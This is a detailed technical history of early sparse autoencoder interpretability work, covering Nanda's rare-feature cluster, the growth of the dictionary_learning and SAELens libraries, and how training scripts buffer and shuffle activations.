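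### The ultra-low-frequency cluster

Both SAEs had a group of features that fired far more rarely than the rest and seemed uninterpretable. The percentages in the table exaggerate the difference because Anthropic counted features that fired on fewer than one token in a million, while Nanda counted those that fired on fewer than one in 10,000. By the end of his run, most of his rare features fired between once in 10,000 and once in about 30,000 tokens, so few would have met Anthropic's definition. But both SAEs had two separate peaks in their histograms of firing rates, which is a better sign of the cluster than any fixed cut-off.

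Some of the difference was real. Nanda suspected his simple way of resetting features. Anthropic's appendix gives this some support, as Bricken and colleagues say there that their own method outperformed re-initialising the weights. Having much less data per feature may also have contributed. The cluster was nearly useless to the SAE, since removing it lowered the loss recovered only from 92% to 91%.

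Nanda then found that almost all the encoder vectors in the cluster pointed in nearly the same direction, which Anthropic had not reported. For 97.5% of the vectors, the cosine similarity with the cluster's average was above 0.95. On one token, 95% of these supposedly rare features fired together. Their decoder vectors, however, pointed in many different directions.

When Nanda trained another SAE on the same language model with a different random seed, the same encoder direction appeared, with a similarity of 0.96 between the two averages. He took this as evidence that the direction reflected something true about the transformer, whereas Bricken and colleagues had called the cluster an artefact of SAE training. The repeat rules out an accident of the starting weights, but a systematic flaw in training would also recur with a new seed, so the result cannot decide between the two explanations.

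Nanda tried several ways to interpret the direction that the rare features shared, without success. The texts that activated it most strongly had little in common, and edits that did not seem to change a text's meaning made it fire less. It did not depend on a few neurons or match the average activation. He then trained a new SAE, keeping its weights at right angles to that direction throughout. The new SAE formed its own cluster of rare features, which shared a different direction.

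The cluster also changed late in training. Every 120 million tokens, Nanda reset any feature that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000. At about 1.6 billion tokens, the rare features began to fire more often and rose above this threshold, so his code stopped resetting them. Their firing rates were still drifting upwards when the run ended at 2 billion tokens.

### Features that are slow to die

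One commenter on Nanda's post suggested that the rare features were still on their way to becoming dead. Anthropic had noticed that more of them die with longer training. The last stage should be slow because a feature's weights change only when it fires, so they change less often as the feature becomes rarer. In batches of 4,096 tokens, a feature that fires once in 10,000 tokens fires about twice every five batches, while one that fires once in a million tokens fires about once every 244 batches.

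The commenter also had an explanation for the shared direction. If a feature contributes nothing useful, the L1 penalty pushes it to fire as little as possible. The best encoder vector for that purpose is the one that minimises

E[ReLU(w · x + b)]

where the average is over the activations x, w is the encoder vector and b is the bias. This problem is the same for every useless feature, so they should all approach the same answer. The direction would have no meaning because nothing selects it for firing on any particular kind of text. There could also be several good answers, which would explain why a new direction appeared when Nanda prohibited the old one. The decoder vectors face no such common pressure, so there is no reason for them to agree.

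The commenter checked this against Nanda's released SAE. An ordinary feature's encoder and decoder vectors should roughly agree, because the feature detects what it helps to reconstruct. Anthropic had found that this agreement was scattered around zero in its rare features, and the commenter found a similar pattern in Nanda's. Anthropic's rare features also had large negative biases, as expected of features that rarely fire, but Nanda's did not.

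Nanda found the argument persuasive, but the drift at 1.6 billion tokens is a problem for it. The commenter predicted that the rare features would keep getting rarer and proposed leaving some of them alone to check, whereas Nanda's had become more frequent. Although his resets make the drift harder to interpret, a dying feature should not start firing more often once the resets stop.

Nanda later trained SAEs on a two-layer model with the same settings, this time on the MLP output. He got truly dead features and fairly few rare ones, so the size of the rare-feature cluster evidently depends on the details of the set-up.

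### Anthropic's explanation

In February 2024, Anthropic published a short note by Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson and Tom Henighan that followed up on Nanda's finding. They reported that the rare features have almost all of their encoder weight on a few neurons that are only weakly active across the whole dataset. Almost all other features have similar weights on those neurons, but they also have large weights on others.

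Their account depends on the decoder bias b_d. A weakly active neuron has almost the same value on every token, so once the SAE has subtracted b_d, the encoder sees a nearly constant number there. Call the list of these constants c. When a useless feature fires, the gradient of the L1 penalty changes its weights and bias as follows, with η for the learning rate:

w ← w − ηλ(x − b_d)

b_e ← b_e − ηλ

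On the weakly active neurons, x − b_d is always close to c, so every update pushes the weights in the direction of −c. The authors argue that the same negative gradients push the weights on all other neurons towards zero. This leaves a vector along −c that is the same for every useless feature.

Such a vector works as an extra negative bias. Suppose two weakly active neurons have constants of 0.1 and −0.2, and a feature gives them weights of −0.5 and 1. Together they contribute −0.05 − 0.2 = −0.25 on every token, as if the feature's bias were lower by 0.25. Huben had shown algebraically that an encoder bias can absorb the subtraction of b_d, so the subtraction does not change what the encoder can compute. It matters here because it changes how the weights move during training.

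This explains most of what puzzled Nanda. The constants come from the language model's activations and the decoder bias, so a new random seed should lead to the same direction. The decoder vectors stay scattered because these features never learned a useful direction to contribute. The same explanation may account for why the direction looked unrelated to the average activation, since strongly active neurons dominate the average. A token on which the quiet neurons were unusually active could activate nearly the whole cluster at once.

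So both sides had been partly right. The direction depends on the transformer, as Nanda had guessed, but the features that share it are a by-product of training the SAE. The note also makes his 60% look less odd, because Anthropic had found that in very wide SAEs most features ended up in the cluster.

The note describes its findings without measurements, and Anthropic asked readers to treat the notes in that update like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. Anthropic confirmed some implications on its own larger models, but did not report a test on gelu-1l or discuss the upward drift. Nanda's attempt to remove the direction is also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the account. Weights at right angles to −c would get no help from the constants, so something else must have aligned the features in the new cluster. The commenter's more general argument fits this result better.

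The note mainly explains what useless features look like, not why so many features become useless. Templeton and colleagues attribute this to the L1 penalty killing features before they find a good direction, which they called a constant struggle. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a similar spiral in more recent SAEs, in which underused features get fewer updates, become less useful and eventually die. To counter this, it proposes an extra training term for features that fire less often than expected.

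The number of dead features also depends on the model the SAE is trained on. According to *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), identical SAEs had almost no dead features on GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. The paper traces the difference to activations whose average lies far from zero. With such an offset, only the features that point roughly towards the average fire at the start, and the rest get no gradient. The bias can correct for the offset, but it learns slowly, and where the offset was large, 75–90% of features were still dead after 2 million steps. Unlike Nanda's features, these were dead from the beginning, so the phenomenon is different. But in both cases a constant part of the activations stops features from learning, which makes it less likely that the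 cluster was just a fault in Nanda's code.

### Should the SAE read the neurons or the MLP's output?

After training his SAEs, Nanda realised that much of what they had learned to reconstruct could not affect the language model. The MLP in gelu-1l has 2,048 neurons, but a matrix called W_out converts their activations into only 512 numbers, which are added to the residual stream. At least 1,536 of the 2,048 dimensions, or 75%, therefore lie in the null space of W_out. Changing an activation along a direction in the null space does not change the output.

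For example, suppose an MLP has four neurons and one output, and W_out adds the first two neurons and ignores the others. The activations (1, 2, 5, 0) and (2, 1, 0, 7) both produce an output of 3, so the difference between them doesn't affect the rest of the model. But an SAE trained on the neurons has a large reconstruction loss if it reconstructs both the same way, so it has to use features to represent the difference.

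Nanda therefore suggested training on the MLP output instead. For gelu-1l, this makes the SAE a quarter of the size and cuts the compute needed to run it by the same factor. The saving matters less for small SAEs, because running the language model takes most of the compute. He guessed that the features would be similar, but he had not tested this. The argument also applies to Anthropic's model, which had the same ratio of MLP neurons to residual stream dimensions.

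The null space covers 75% of the dimensions, but the SAE may spend less than 75% of its capacity on it, because activations may vary mainly along the directions that W_out passes on. Nanda measured how much of each encoder and decoder vector lay in the null space. For a random vector, the share would be about 75%, give or take 1.3 percentage points. The real vectors varied much more and included more extreme cases, so some features affect the rest of the model much more than others. Training on the neurons also shows which of them help compute a feature, which an SAE trained on the MLP's output cannot show.

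### Early reuse

Nanda called his training code scrappy, but one early user trained a set of SAEs with it on GPT-2 Small, OpenAI's 12-layer model from 2019, and shared them online with a demonstration notebook. The user trained each SAE on 1 billion tokens of OpenWebText, half as many as Nanda had used. The set covered the MLP output and the residual stream at the start of a layer, but not the neurons themselves.

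## How did dictionary_learning and SAELens grow out of research scripts?

Anyone who wanted to use Nanda's training code had to be willing to read and repair it. Within four months of its release, two more codebases appeared, and both later became shared libraries. Samuel Marks and Aaron Mueller published dictionary_learning on 5 December 2023. On 2 February 2024, Joseph Bloom released SAEs for GPT-2 Small, together with the scripts that became SAELens. All three wrote their code because they needed SAEs for their own research. SAELens became an installable package two months after Bloom's release, and dictionary_learning became one fourteen months after it was published.

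### Dictionaries for a stalled project

Marks and Mueller wanted to work on an application of dictionary learning but had no dictionaries, so they trained their own. They released these dictionaries and the training code in *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure* because they thought other researchers were in the same position. Others could start projects with these dictionaries and swap in better ones later.

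They used Pythia-70M, the six-layer model that Cunningham's group had studied, and attached an SAE to the MLP output of every layer. Nanda had recommended using this 512-dimensional vector instead of the neurons. They trained each SAE on about 800 million tokens of the Pile. One set had 8,192 features per layer and an L1 coefficient of 0.001, and the other had 32,768 features per layer and a coefficient of 0.003. The table covers three of the six layers, numbered from 0.

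| Layer | Features | L0 | Features alive | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,192 | 10 | 99.8% | 98.4% |
| 0 | 32,768 | 3 | 17.4% | 94.6% |
| 3 | 8,192 | 175 | 58.8% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 32,768 | 40 | 22.6% | 76.5% |
| 5 | 8,192 | 235 | 67.2% | 97.2% |
| 5 | 32,768 | 44 | 13.0% | 93.1% |

In layer 5, the smaller SAE was hardly sparse, using an average of 235 features per token (its L0) to reconstruct 512-dimensional activations. A commenter had found that SAEs with an L0 above 100 on Pythia-70M learn mostly features that respond to several unrelated things. The larger SAEs were much sparser, but most of their features never fired. In five of the six layers, the larger dictionary had fewer live features than the smaller one. In layer 5, for example, 13% of the larger dictionary's 32,768 features were live, or about 4,300, compared with about 5,500 in the smaller dictionary. Marks thought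 the L1 coefficient of 0.003 had been too large.

Marks guessed that the dictionaries were "decent, but not amazing", and he doubted that the set with the better scores was actually better. When he and Mueller looked through the features, the larger dictionaries seemed more interpretable, though it was hard to tell. In the later layers, the smaller dictionaries had a group of features that fired very often. Marks suspected that these features were uninterpretable but helped with reconstruction, which would make the smaller dictionaries' scores deceptively good.

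He tested part of this in the comments. From the smaller layer 3 SAE, he deleted the 2,041 features that fired on more than 3.8% of tokens, a quarter of the dictionary. This cut L0 from 175 to just under 40, about the same as in the larger SAE. He predicted that loss recovered would fall to about 72%, but it fell only to 77.9%. The pruned SAE recovered slightly more of the loss than the larger SAE, although it reconstructed the activations less accurately. Marks took this to mean that the very frequent features mostly rebuild parts of the activation that matter little to the model's predictions. He tested only one layer, but the result shows that reconstruction error and loss recovered can rank two SAEs in opposite orders.

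He also described four random features from that layer, all outside the very frequent group:

- One fired on 0.3% of tokens, on the line break that ends the "field of the invention" section of patent applications.
- One fired on 0.9% of tokens, and seemed to respond to "is" in the phrase "this is".
- One fired on 2.6% of tokens, on the last token of longer words in file and variable names.
- One fired on 3.5% of tokens, and mixed terms from mathematical formulas, words in web addresses and other unrelated text.

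Marks and Mueller noted that their features fired much more often than Anthropic's or Nanda's. They could not tell whether the cause was Pythia's multiple layers or their different training settings. But after layer 0, few of their features fired on just a single token, which is encouraging given Anthropic's results with shuffled weights.

### The first version of dictionary_learning

The training code mostly followed Anthropic's written recipe, including its method of resampling dead features, which Marks called a "wacky scheme". He and Mueller made two changes. They used a buffer because, like Nanda, they lacked the space to store every activation. They also raised the learning rate gradually at the start because the Adam optimiser, which adjusts the weights, was otherwise causing too many features to die in the first few steps.

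The repository also contained two ideas that Marks and Mueller had tried briefly. One replaced the L1 penalty with an entropy penalty, which left features either dead or firing on nearly every input. The other was an "MLP stretcher", a network that predicts an MLP's output from its input through a wide, sparse hidden layer. They hoped each hidden unit would act like a neuron in a much larger MLP and have a single meaning. The results seemed decent, but they did not pursue the idea. Other researchers later developed it under the name transcoder.

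An SAE trainer needs to read a language model's internal activations as the model runs. Marks and Mueller did this with nnsight, a library that Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and others were developing in David Bau's lab. With nnsight, a researcher can load a model in its original form and read or change the inputs and outputs of a chosen module. It was designed partly so that researchers could move an experiment from Pythia-70M to a 70-billion-parameter model, spread over several GPUs, with little rewriting. In December 2023 nnsight was still unfinished, and Marks warned readers to expect occasional bugs and memory leaks.

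### Bloom's scripts and the GPT-2 Small release

Bloom, a former computational biologist, wrote his code during the winter 2023–24 round of the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which pairs people entering the field with experienced researchers. Nanda and Conmy mentored him. He kept the code in a repository called mats_sae_training.

The early entries in SAELens's change history, republished by the software security company Safety, are Bloom's working notes. He began with toy models, as Conjecture's researchers had, and recorded a "First successful run on toy models". He then moved on to language models, at one point saving a version as "basic-lm-training-currently-broken". He kept his research notebooks and training code together at first and separated them later.

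Bloom used the scripts to train 12 SAEs, which he released in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. He chose GPT-2 Small because interpretability researchers had already studied it extensively, and the residual stream because it contains the sum of all earlier layers' outputs. Each SAE takes as input the residual stream just before one of the model's 12 layers, so the input to the layer 0 SAE is the embeddings. Each has 24,576 features, 32 times the 768 dimensions of an activation. The table shows four of the SAEs. The last column is the model's loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations, and the normal loss is 3.3.

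| Layer | L0 | Features alive | Loss with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 80.0% | 3.32 |
| 4 | 33 | 97.7% | 3.44 |
| 9 | 71 | 100% | 3.45 |
| 11 | 59 | 100% | 3.57 |

Bloom's own summary of the post gives an L0 of 5 for layer 0, but his full table has 12.24.

The Hugging Face page for *GPT2-Small-SAEs*, where anyone can download the weights, lists the training settings. Each SAE trained on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, or about 12,000 tokens per feature. Nanda had used ten times as many per feature, and Anthropic more than 150 times as many. Bloom at first attributed much of this reduction in tokens to ghost gradients, but they contained a bug and had not worked as he intended.

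Bloom called the reconstruction scores pretty good, and a commenter objected. Working from memory, the commenter estimated that a rise of 0.3 in loss was roughly the difference between Pythia models with 2.8 billion and 410 million parameters. Inserting a single SAE at a late layer could therefore raise the loss about as much as shrinking the model sevenfold, and inserting all 12 at once would presumably raise it more. Another reader replied that losses on different text, with different tokenisers, are not directly comparable.

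Bloom accepted the main point and proposed saying only that the scores were good compared with his previous results. In the post he had compared SAEs to DNA sequencing, which gave biology a new kind of raw data. He now used the same comparison to warn that a small average error in an SAE could do a lot of damage, just as one or two wrong bases in a sequenced gene may kill bacteria that receive a printed copy of it.

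### Advice from mentors and from Anthropic

Bloom named three methods, all from other researchers, that had helped him most. One was ghost gradients, from an update that Anthropic published in January 2024. Another was starting the decoder bias at the geometric median of the activations, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Anthropic had recommended this too, but Bloom had not implemented it earlier. He also named a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training, which Conmy had found kept features alive.

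Some of the advice was private. Bloom thanked Anthropic's interpretability team for "continually sharing their advice", as well as his mentors and others in his MATS group. His code refilled its buffer when it was half empty, a practice inherited from Nanda's code. When a reader asked why, Bloom explained that Anthropic's researchers had told Nanda to avoid batches with many tokens from the same text.

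Marks and Mueller mention no such help from Anthropic and cite only its paper and Nanda's write-up for their training method. Their code is therefore somewhat better evidence than Bloom's results that outsiders could rebuild the method from published descriptions. Bloom's results show how well the method worked for someone who could also ask its developers questions.

### Feature dashboards and Neuronpedia

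Twelve SAEs with 24,576 features each have almost 295,000 features in total, and it is hard to learn much about them from their weights alone. Bloom examined them using Callum McDougall's copy of the dashboards in Anthropic's feature browser. In layer 2, Bloom found a feature for the word "President" that promoted the first names of presidents. Layer 5 had a feature for Star Wars and another that fired on short passages of thanks or apology.

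Bloom built the dashboards from 24,576 texts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. A feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens would have about 31 examples in that sample, and one that fires once in a million would have about three. He also warned that dashboards can be very misleading because they rely on a feature's strongest examples, and he suggested finding misleading dashboards as a project for newcomers. McDougall's code later became a separate library, sae_vis, and Bloom's repository switched to it.

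At first, people had to download the dashboards as files. Soon after Bloom's post appeared, Johnny Lin put the SAEs on Neuronpedia, his website for browsing the internal units of language models. He named the collection res-jb, for "Residuals by Joseph Bloom". Lin initially generated data for more than 3,000 features in each layer, and the site later added the rest. Visitors could describe a feature and have GPT-4 score the description, and Lin's description of a Star Wars feature scored 96.

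Someone who found an interesting feature on Neuronpedia could download the SAE, attach it to GPT-2 and check what the feature did, an option visitors to Anthropic's browser didn't have. Lin then contributed code to Bloom's repository that generated a new SAE's data and uploaded it to Neuronpedia.

### From mats_sae_training to SAELens

Bloom's scripts became a package largely through David Chanin's work. In early 2024, Chanin added type checks, automated tests and proper dependency management, and then set up a package called sae_lens. piwheels' *sae-lens* page dates version 0.1.0 to 6 April 2024. The name may be slightly older, since the project description in Bloom and Chanin's *SAE Lens* (2024) opens with an image dated 21 March.

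The change history does not record why the library was renamed SAELens. The old name referred to a training programme that Bloom was taking part in, which would have been odd for a library that other people were supposed to install. The new name resembles TransformerLens, the library Bloom's code used to read activations.

Chanin also set up a tool that reads the label on each code change, chooses the next version number and publishes the release. Any change labelled as breaking users' existing code raises the major version. As a result, SAELens had 26 releases in its first 52 days and reached version 3.0.0 on 28 May 2024. The major version is a poor guide to how much changed. Safety's *Sae-lens* page shows that the breaking change in 2.0.0, released on 10 May, renamed the batch-size settings to specify whether a number counted tokens or whole texts. Later that month, one developer deliberately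 left the label off a breaking change, writing, "I don't want to keep bumping the major version".

Version 3.0.0 was a real rewrite. The developers separated the code for training an SAE from the code for using one. They also moved in a class from TransformerLens called HookedSAETransformer, with which a user can insert SAEs into a running model. The class can add back the SAE's error:

x = x̂ + ε

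Here ε is the part of the activation x that the reconstruction x̂ misses. With ε included, the model behaves exactly as before, so a researcher can change one feature and attribute any difference in the output to that change. Around the same time, the developers simplified the code by removing support for training several SAEs in parallel and for resuming interrupted runs. They restored the ability to resume runs in October 2025.

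Versions 4.0.0 and 5.0.0 followed on 15 October and 29 November 2024. By then people were using SAELens for much more than Bloom's SAEs. In August, version 3.14.0 had added support for loading Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's large collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. In November, version 4.1.0 added training for JumpReLU SAEs, in which each feature fires only above its own learned threshold.

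Version 6.0.0 came out on 14 July 2025, after eleven weeks of test releases. In the migration guide, SAELens' developers write that they expect most users to load existing SAEs rather than train new ones. They also removed training options that had become obsolete or confusing, including:

- ghost gradients
- the choice of starting value for the decoder bias, which now always starts at zero
- the division of the reconstruction error by a measure of the activations' size
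- the setting that gave the number of features as a multiple of the activation's size.

Bloom had used all of these for GPT-2 Small, so the current library no longer contains the recipe that produced its best-known early SAEs. Repeating that training run would require an old version.

Bloom and Chanin maintained SAELens in 2024. *SAELens* (Bloom, Tigges and colleagues, 2024) credits them, Curt Tigges and Anthony Duong as authors, and GitHub listed 58 contributors by the end of 2025. In October 2025 the repository moved from Bloom's personal account to that of Decode Research, which also runs Neuronpedia. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) names Chanin as the library's active developer and lists recent additions, including tools for training SAEs on synthetic data. Bloom's scripts had also started with synthetic data.

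SAELens' documentation still listed version 6 as current in April 2026. Version 6 was probably still current on 9 November 2026, since *The Residual Stream*, the Neuronpedia blog that now covers SAELens updates, had run no headline about a version 7 by then.

### How dictionary_learning became a package

Marks's repository changed more slowly and had no numbered release until version 0.1.0 came out on 12 February 2025, one day after SAELens reached 5.4.2. Chanin wrote the packaging code for this library too, and used the same kind of automated release tool.

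dictionary_learning's *Releases* (2025) page shows how much had changed since December 2023. The code now had a separate trainer class for each type of SAE, containing its loss and update rules. Besides the standard L1 version and JumpReLU SAEs, the trainers covered four other types:

- **Gated SAEs** use one calculation for whether a feature fires and another for how strongly.
- **TopK SAEs** keep only the k largest feature values on each token, so the researcher sets L0 directly.
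- **BatchTopK SAEs** apply the same limit on average over a batch, so some tokens can use more features than others.
- **Matryoshka SAEs** contain nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the activation without the larger ones around it.

Adam Karvonen, an interpretability researcher, contributed several of the later changes, including the Matryoshka trainer, fixes to JumpReLU training and an end-to-end test that trains an SAE and compares the results with expected values. Such tests matter because an SAE with a mistake in its loss usually still trains and produces plausible numbers. Other changes in the same release corrected the reconstruction loss of the standard SAE and the extra loss term that TopK SAEs use to revive dead features.

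Before the package existed, some researchers copied the whole repository into their own projects, and the release includes a fix for people using it that way. Others made forks, some of which train crosscoders, which are SAEs that read activations from several layers, or from two related models, at once.

### What each library lets a user change

In SAELens, a researcher fills in a configuration, and the library loads the model, collects the activations and trains the SAE. The example in the migration guide uses the MLP output of a small one-layer model trained on children's stories. Its configuration specifies where to read the activations (blocks.0.hook_mlp_out), a text dataset, 16,384 features, an L1 coefficient of 5 and 100 million training tokens.

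In dictionary_learning, a user trains SAEs by writing a short script. The script loads the model with nnsight, selects an MLP module, creates a buffer that collects the module's activations, and passes the buffer to the training function with a list of trainer settings. Each entry in the list produces its own SAE from the same activations, so a single run can compare several L1 coefficients. SAELens had a similar feature until its developers removed it in May 2024.

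The location name in the SAELens example comes from TransformerLens, which Nanda created. TransformerLens rebuilds each supported model in one standard form and names every point inside it, so the same name refers to the first layer's MLP output in GPT-2, Pythia or any other supported model. This makes it easy to reuse an SAE or repeat an experiment on another model, but someone has to add each new kind of model to TransformerLens first. nnsight works with the model's original code, so it can handle new models sooner, but the user has to know what each model's modules are called.

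These differences made it hard to move SAEs between the libraries. When Marks wanted to check Bloom's SAEs with his own code, he needed a new part of nnsight, written by Caden Juang, that could run TransformerLens models. He called it a "crazy Frankenstein marriage" of nnsight and TransformerLens and wrote that his check would have been very hard without it. At first he got much worse scores than Bloom, mainly because he tested the SAEs on longer texts.

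A user of dictionary_learning changes how an SAE learns by editing a trainer class or writing a new one. Before version 6, a SAELens user mostly chose from a long list of options that covered every type of SAE, including many that did not apply to the type she was training. Version 6 gave each type its own class and settings, and SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* page directs users to separate configurations for standard, gated, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs. Version 6 also separated SAE training from the code that runs language models, so that researchers could train SAEs on other kinds of model, such as vision models. Both changes brought SAELens closer to the way dictionary_learning already worked.

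The choice of model-access library also matters less than it did. SAELens' documentation now explains how to use its SAEs with nnsight or with a model's original code, although TransformerLens still has the closest integration. Neuronpedia, which relies heavily on SAELens, uses nnsight for several large models. SAELens and dictionary_learning also share code. SAELens' *Releases* (2025) page lists an October 2025 change that aligned its Matryoshka SAEs with the version in dictionary_learning.

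## How do the training scripts supply activations?

Training an SAE takes hundreds of millions or billions of activations in random order, more than most outside researchers could store. In Nanda's run, each activation was 2,048 numbers of 4 bytes, or about 8 kilobytes, so the 2 billion activations he trained on would have filled about 16 terabytes. He, and later Marks, Mueller and Bloom, therefore used an activation buffer, a small shuffled stock that the script refills during training.

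The scripts shuffle activations because a language model produces them in text order. Neighbouring tokens usually share a language, subject and format, so their activations are similar. A batch of 4,096 activations drawn in order from 128-token texts covers only 32 texts. If none of them is in Arabic, a feature for Arabic script learns nothing from that batch, and if one is, the feature may fire on more than a hundred of its tokens.

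Bricken and colleagues solved this by storing the activations. They ran their transformer on 40 million texts, took 250 activations from each and shuffled all 10 billion together, which requires about 20 terabytes at 4 bytes a number. They thought that using too many tokens per text, or repeating passes over the same data, increased the number of dead features, which fits their advice to Nanda about mixing texts within a batch.

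### The half-empty buffer

Conmy's version of Nanda's method used a buffer of 2¹⁹ (524,288) activations, texts of 128 tokens and batches of 4,096.

1. Run the language model on 4,096 texts and put all their activations in the buffer.
2. Shuffle the buffer.
3. Take the next 4,096 activations, update the SAE, and repeat until half the buffer is used up, which takes 64 batches.
4. Run the model on 2,048 new texts and write their activations over the used half.
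5. Return to step 2.

After the script has run for a while, each batch contains tokens from about 3,000 texts instead of 32, partly because the script refills the buffer when it is half empty. The older half of the buffer holds only what is left of earlier texts, so a batch contains a third fewer pairs of tokens from the same text than it would if the script emptied the buffer before refilling it.

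However, tokens from one text still arrive close together. The script uses about half of a new text's 128 activations before the next refill, then about half of the remainder before each later refill. Only one or two are left after 400 batches, while a run of 2 billion tokens has about 488,000 batches. Nanda warned that this "may still be bad". Anthropic's full shuffle spread each text's activations across the whole run.

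Shuffling also can't add activations from positions beyond the length of the texts. With 128-token texts, the buffer never contains an activation from the 500th token of a document, and Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 Small later did much worse on longer texts. Conmy wrote in *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* that his 128-token length should ideally have been larger and had "accidentally stuck from early testing". Short texts do make the buffer more varied, since Conmy's holds 4,096 texts of 128 tokens but would hold only 512 texts of 1,024 tokens. The experiments in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still used 128-token texts.

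### 1.5 million of what?

Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* describes a buffer of activations from 1.5 million prompts of 128 tokens each, but he almost certainly meant 1.5 million activations. A buffer of 1.5 million prompts would hold 192 million activations, or about 1.6 terabytes, and Nanda trained on one graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory. Half of that buffer would also last for more than 23,000 batches, so tokens from the same prompt would often be thousands of batches apart, whereas he wrote that they were in "nearby" batches.

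A buffer of 1.5 million activations would take up 12 gigabytes, and half of it would last for about 180 batches. These figures are inferred from arithmetic rather than from the settings in his code. The buffers that Conmy and Bloom modelled on his held around half a million activations.

A later paper by Marks, Mueller and others, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), seems to contain the opposite mistake. It describes a buffer of 10,000 tokens and batches of 2¹⁴ = 16,384, but a buffer cannot supply a batch larger than itself. The batch size must be right, because 120,000 training steps of that size give the 2 billion tokens the paper reports. The buffer therefore probably holds activations from 10,000 texts, up to 1.28 million in total. Someone who followed the written descriptions would make the earlier buffer about 128 times too large and this one about 128 times too small.

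### The copies

The table compares each early codebase's buffer with the storage its whole training run would have needed, at 4 bytes per number.

| | Text length | Buffer | Buffer size | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda | 128 tokens | Probably 1.5 million activations | 12 GB | 16 TB |
| Marks and Mueller | Up to 128 tokens | A few thousand texts | About 1 GB | 1.6 TB |
| Conmy | 128 tokens | 524,288 activations | 4.3 GB | 2 TB |
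| Bloom | 128 tokens | About 500,000 activations | 1.5 GB | 0.9 TB |

The scripts differ in how they handle short documents. Marks explained in the comments on *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* that he trained on texts of varying length, up to 128 tokens, and used left padding, which adds filler tokens to the front of shorter texts so that the model can process texts of different lengths together. He thought this might be one reason his SAEs performed better on long texts than Bloom's did. Another commenter thought the language models were the more likely cause, because GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position and Pythia does not.

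Marks's later paper used the first 128 tokens of random documents, so its SAEs were trained on only the opening of any longer document. Shuffling the buffer does not add the missing tokens.

A reader of Bloom's post noticed that Nanda's code had no separate test set, and asked whether the buffer ever reused text. Bloom replied that he never trained on the same activation twice and tested his SAEs on newly sampled texts. He wasn't worried about overfitting, because OpenWebText has far more tokens than he ever trained an SAE on.

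### Does the shuffling matter?

Conmy tested this in 2023 on gelu-1l, expecting training to be much worse without the shuffle. Instead, the three SAEs he trained without it had a better trade-off between L0 and loss recovered than his best shuffled runs. But he still did not recommend dropping the shuffle. The result comes from a few unpolished runs, some of which he had stopped early, and he did not check whether the features were as interpretable. His data loader also shuffled the order of the documents by default, so even his unshuffled batches mixed 32 unrelated texts.

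Shuffling seems to matter more with longer texts. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which Conmy co-wrote, reports that shuffling a buffer of a million activations was important for Pythia-2.8B with texts of 2,048 tokens. The paper contrasts this with his earlier finding but does not give the size of the effect. The difference makes sense, since 4,096 activations taken in order would come from only two such texts. But the model was also much larger, so text length may not be the whole explanation.

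Evidence from a different kind of training suggests that mixing tokens from many texts in each batch may not always matter much. Some researchers train an SAE to preserve the language model's predictions, which means running the rest of the model on the SAE's reconstructions of a whole text, so the tokens must stay in order and can't be shuffled. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) compared batches of 2 texts with batches of 32, each text 1,024 tokens long, and found only minor, insignificant differences on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. But these runs fine-tuned SAEs that had already finished ordinary training, and lasted only 25 million tokens, so they don't show that an SAE could learn its features from scratch on batches of two texts.

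Larger projects mostly kept the shuffle without measuring how thorough it had to be. For *Gemma Scope* (2024), researchers at Google DeepMind trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion activations, shuffled in groups of about a million. They guessed that a perfect shuffle would not help much, but said they had not checked this systematically. *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, used texts of up to 1,024 tokens and a buffer that the training code refilled and reshuffled at regular intervals. Both projects left out activations from the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text.

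Buffers of a million activations are still common. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used one and described the resulting shuffle as "reasonably uniform". It also trained the SAEs for all the layers it studied at the same time, so the language model only had to run once.

SAELens still uses a buffer. With the tutorial settings in Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, it runs the language model on 16 texts of 256 tokens at a time and keeps 64 batches in the buffer. If each batch is one run of the model, the buffer holds 262,144 activations, about half as many as Bloom's.

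### Storing activations after all

A buffer saves disk space, but the script discards each activation after use. Trying another dictionary size or L1 coefficient later requires running the language model again, and the model is often much larger than the SAE. If the activations are stored, the model only has to run once.

*Training a Sparse Autoencoder in less than 30 minutes* (2024) describes training an SAE in 26 minutes on activations already saved to S3, Amazon's online storage service, and says such training typically takes three to four hours. But the 26 minutes exclude the time spent generating the activations, so most of the time is saved only when someone trains a second SAE on the same data.

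For very large models, storage is a serious problem again. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes collecting activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a large open-weight model, over 3 billion tokens. The activations took up about 33 terabytes even after compression. At 100 tokens per second, collecting them would have taken nearly a year, so Goodfire used software built to serve language models to many users at high speed.

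Researchers can save space by storing fewer activations and training on each one many times. Bricken and colleagues advised against this, saying that avoiding repeated data was important for the best results, but they did not publish the comparison behind the advice. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) tested how much repetition an SAE can tolerate. The SAEs were trained on activations from Llama-3.1 8B, with the total number of training tokens fixed and the number of distinct activations varied. The smallest stores held 1/128 of the total, so the SAE trained on each activation 128 times.

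The danger of a small store is that a rare feature never appears in it. If tokens were independent, a feature that fires with probability p would be missing from a store of U activations with probability

(1 − p)^U

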